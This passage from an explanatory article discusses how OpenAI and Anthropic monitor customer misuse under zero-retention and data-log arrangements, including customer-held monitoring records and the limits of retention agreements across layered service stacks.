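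Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while keeping the zero-retention protections. If it works, OpenAI's staff would learn that something looks wrong without receiving the conversation. Software would still have to read the conversation to produce the signal, and the system would have to carry some information between interactions. A narrower signal would also make it harder for a person to tell a real violation from a false alarm.

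Customers also worried about more than safety reviews. According to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, some large companies feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property, so they demanded new guarantees or reduced or stopped their use.

The data retention change that Anthropic announced in September affects who holds the records more than whether they exist. It is therefore less of a reversal than CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. Anthropic lets all commercial customers use Fable 5.2 under its standard policies. For organisations that have difficulty letting Anthropic hold their data, it is phasing in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from autumn 2026. These combine automated monitoring with an option to keep the retained monitoring data in cloud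 infrastructure that the customer controls.

This arrangement suits a bank that has its own security staff and wants to know if an employee misuses a model. It suits a reseller much less, because the reseller would be storing the evidence against itself. Anthropic would need a way to stop the customer from altering or deleting the records, and a way to examine them when it suspects the customer.

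A zero-retention agreement also covers only one layer of a stack. If the web shop's gateway had one with company C, C would delete the shop's code after answering, but the gateway and company A could keep their own copies for years. The shop's owner could ask company A to delete its copy, but would have no contract with the gateway and might not know that the gateway had a copy.
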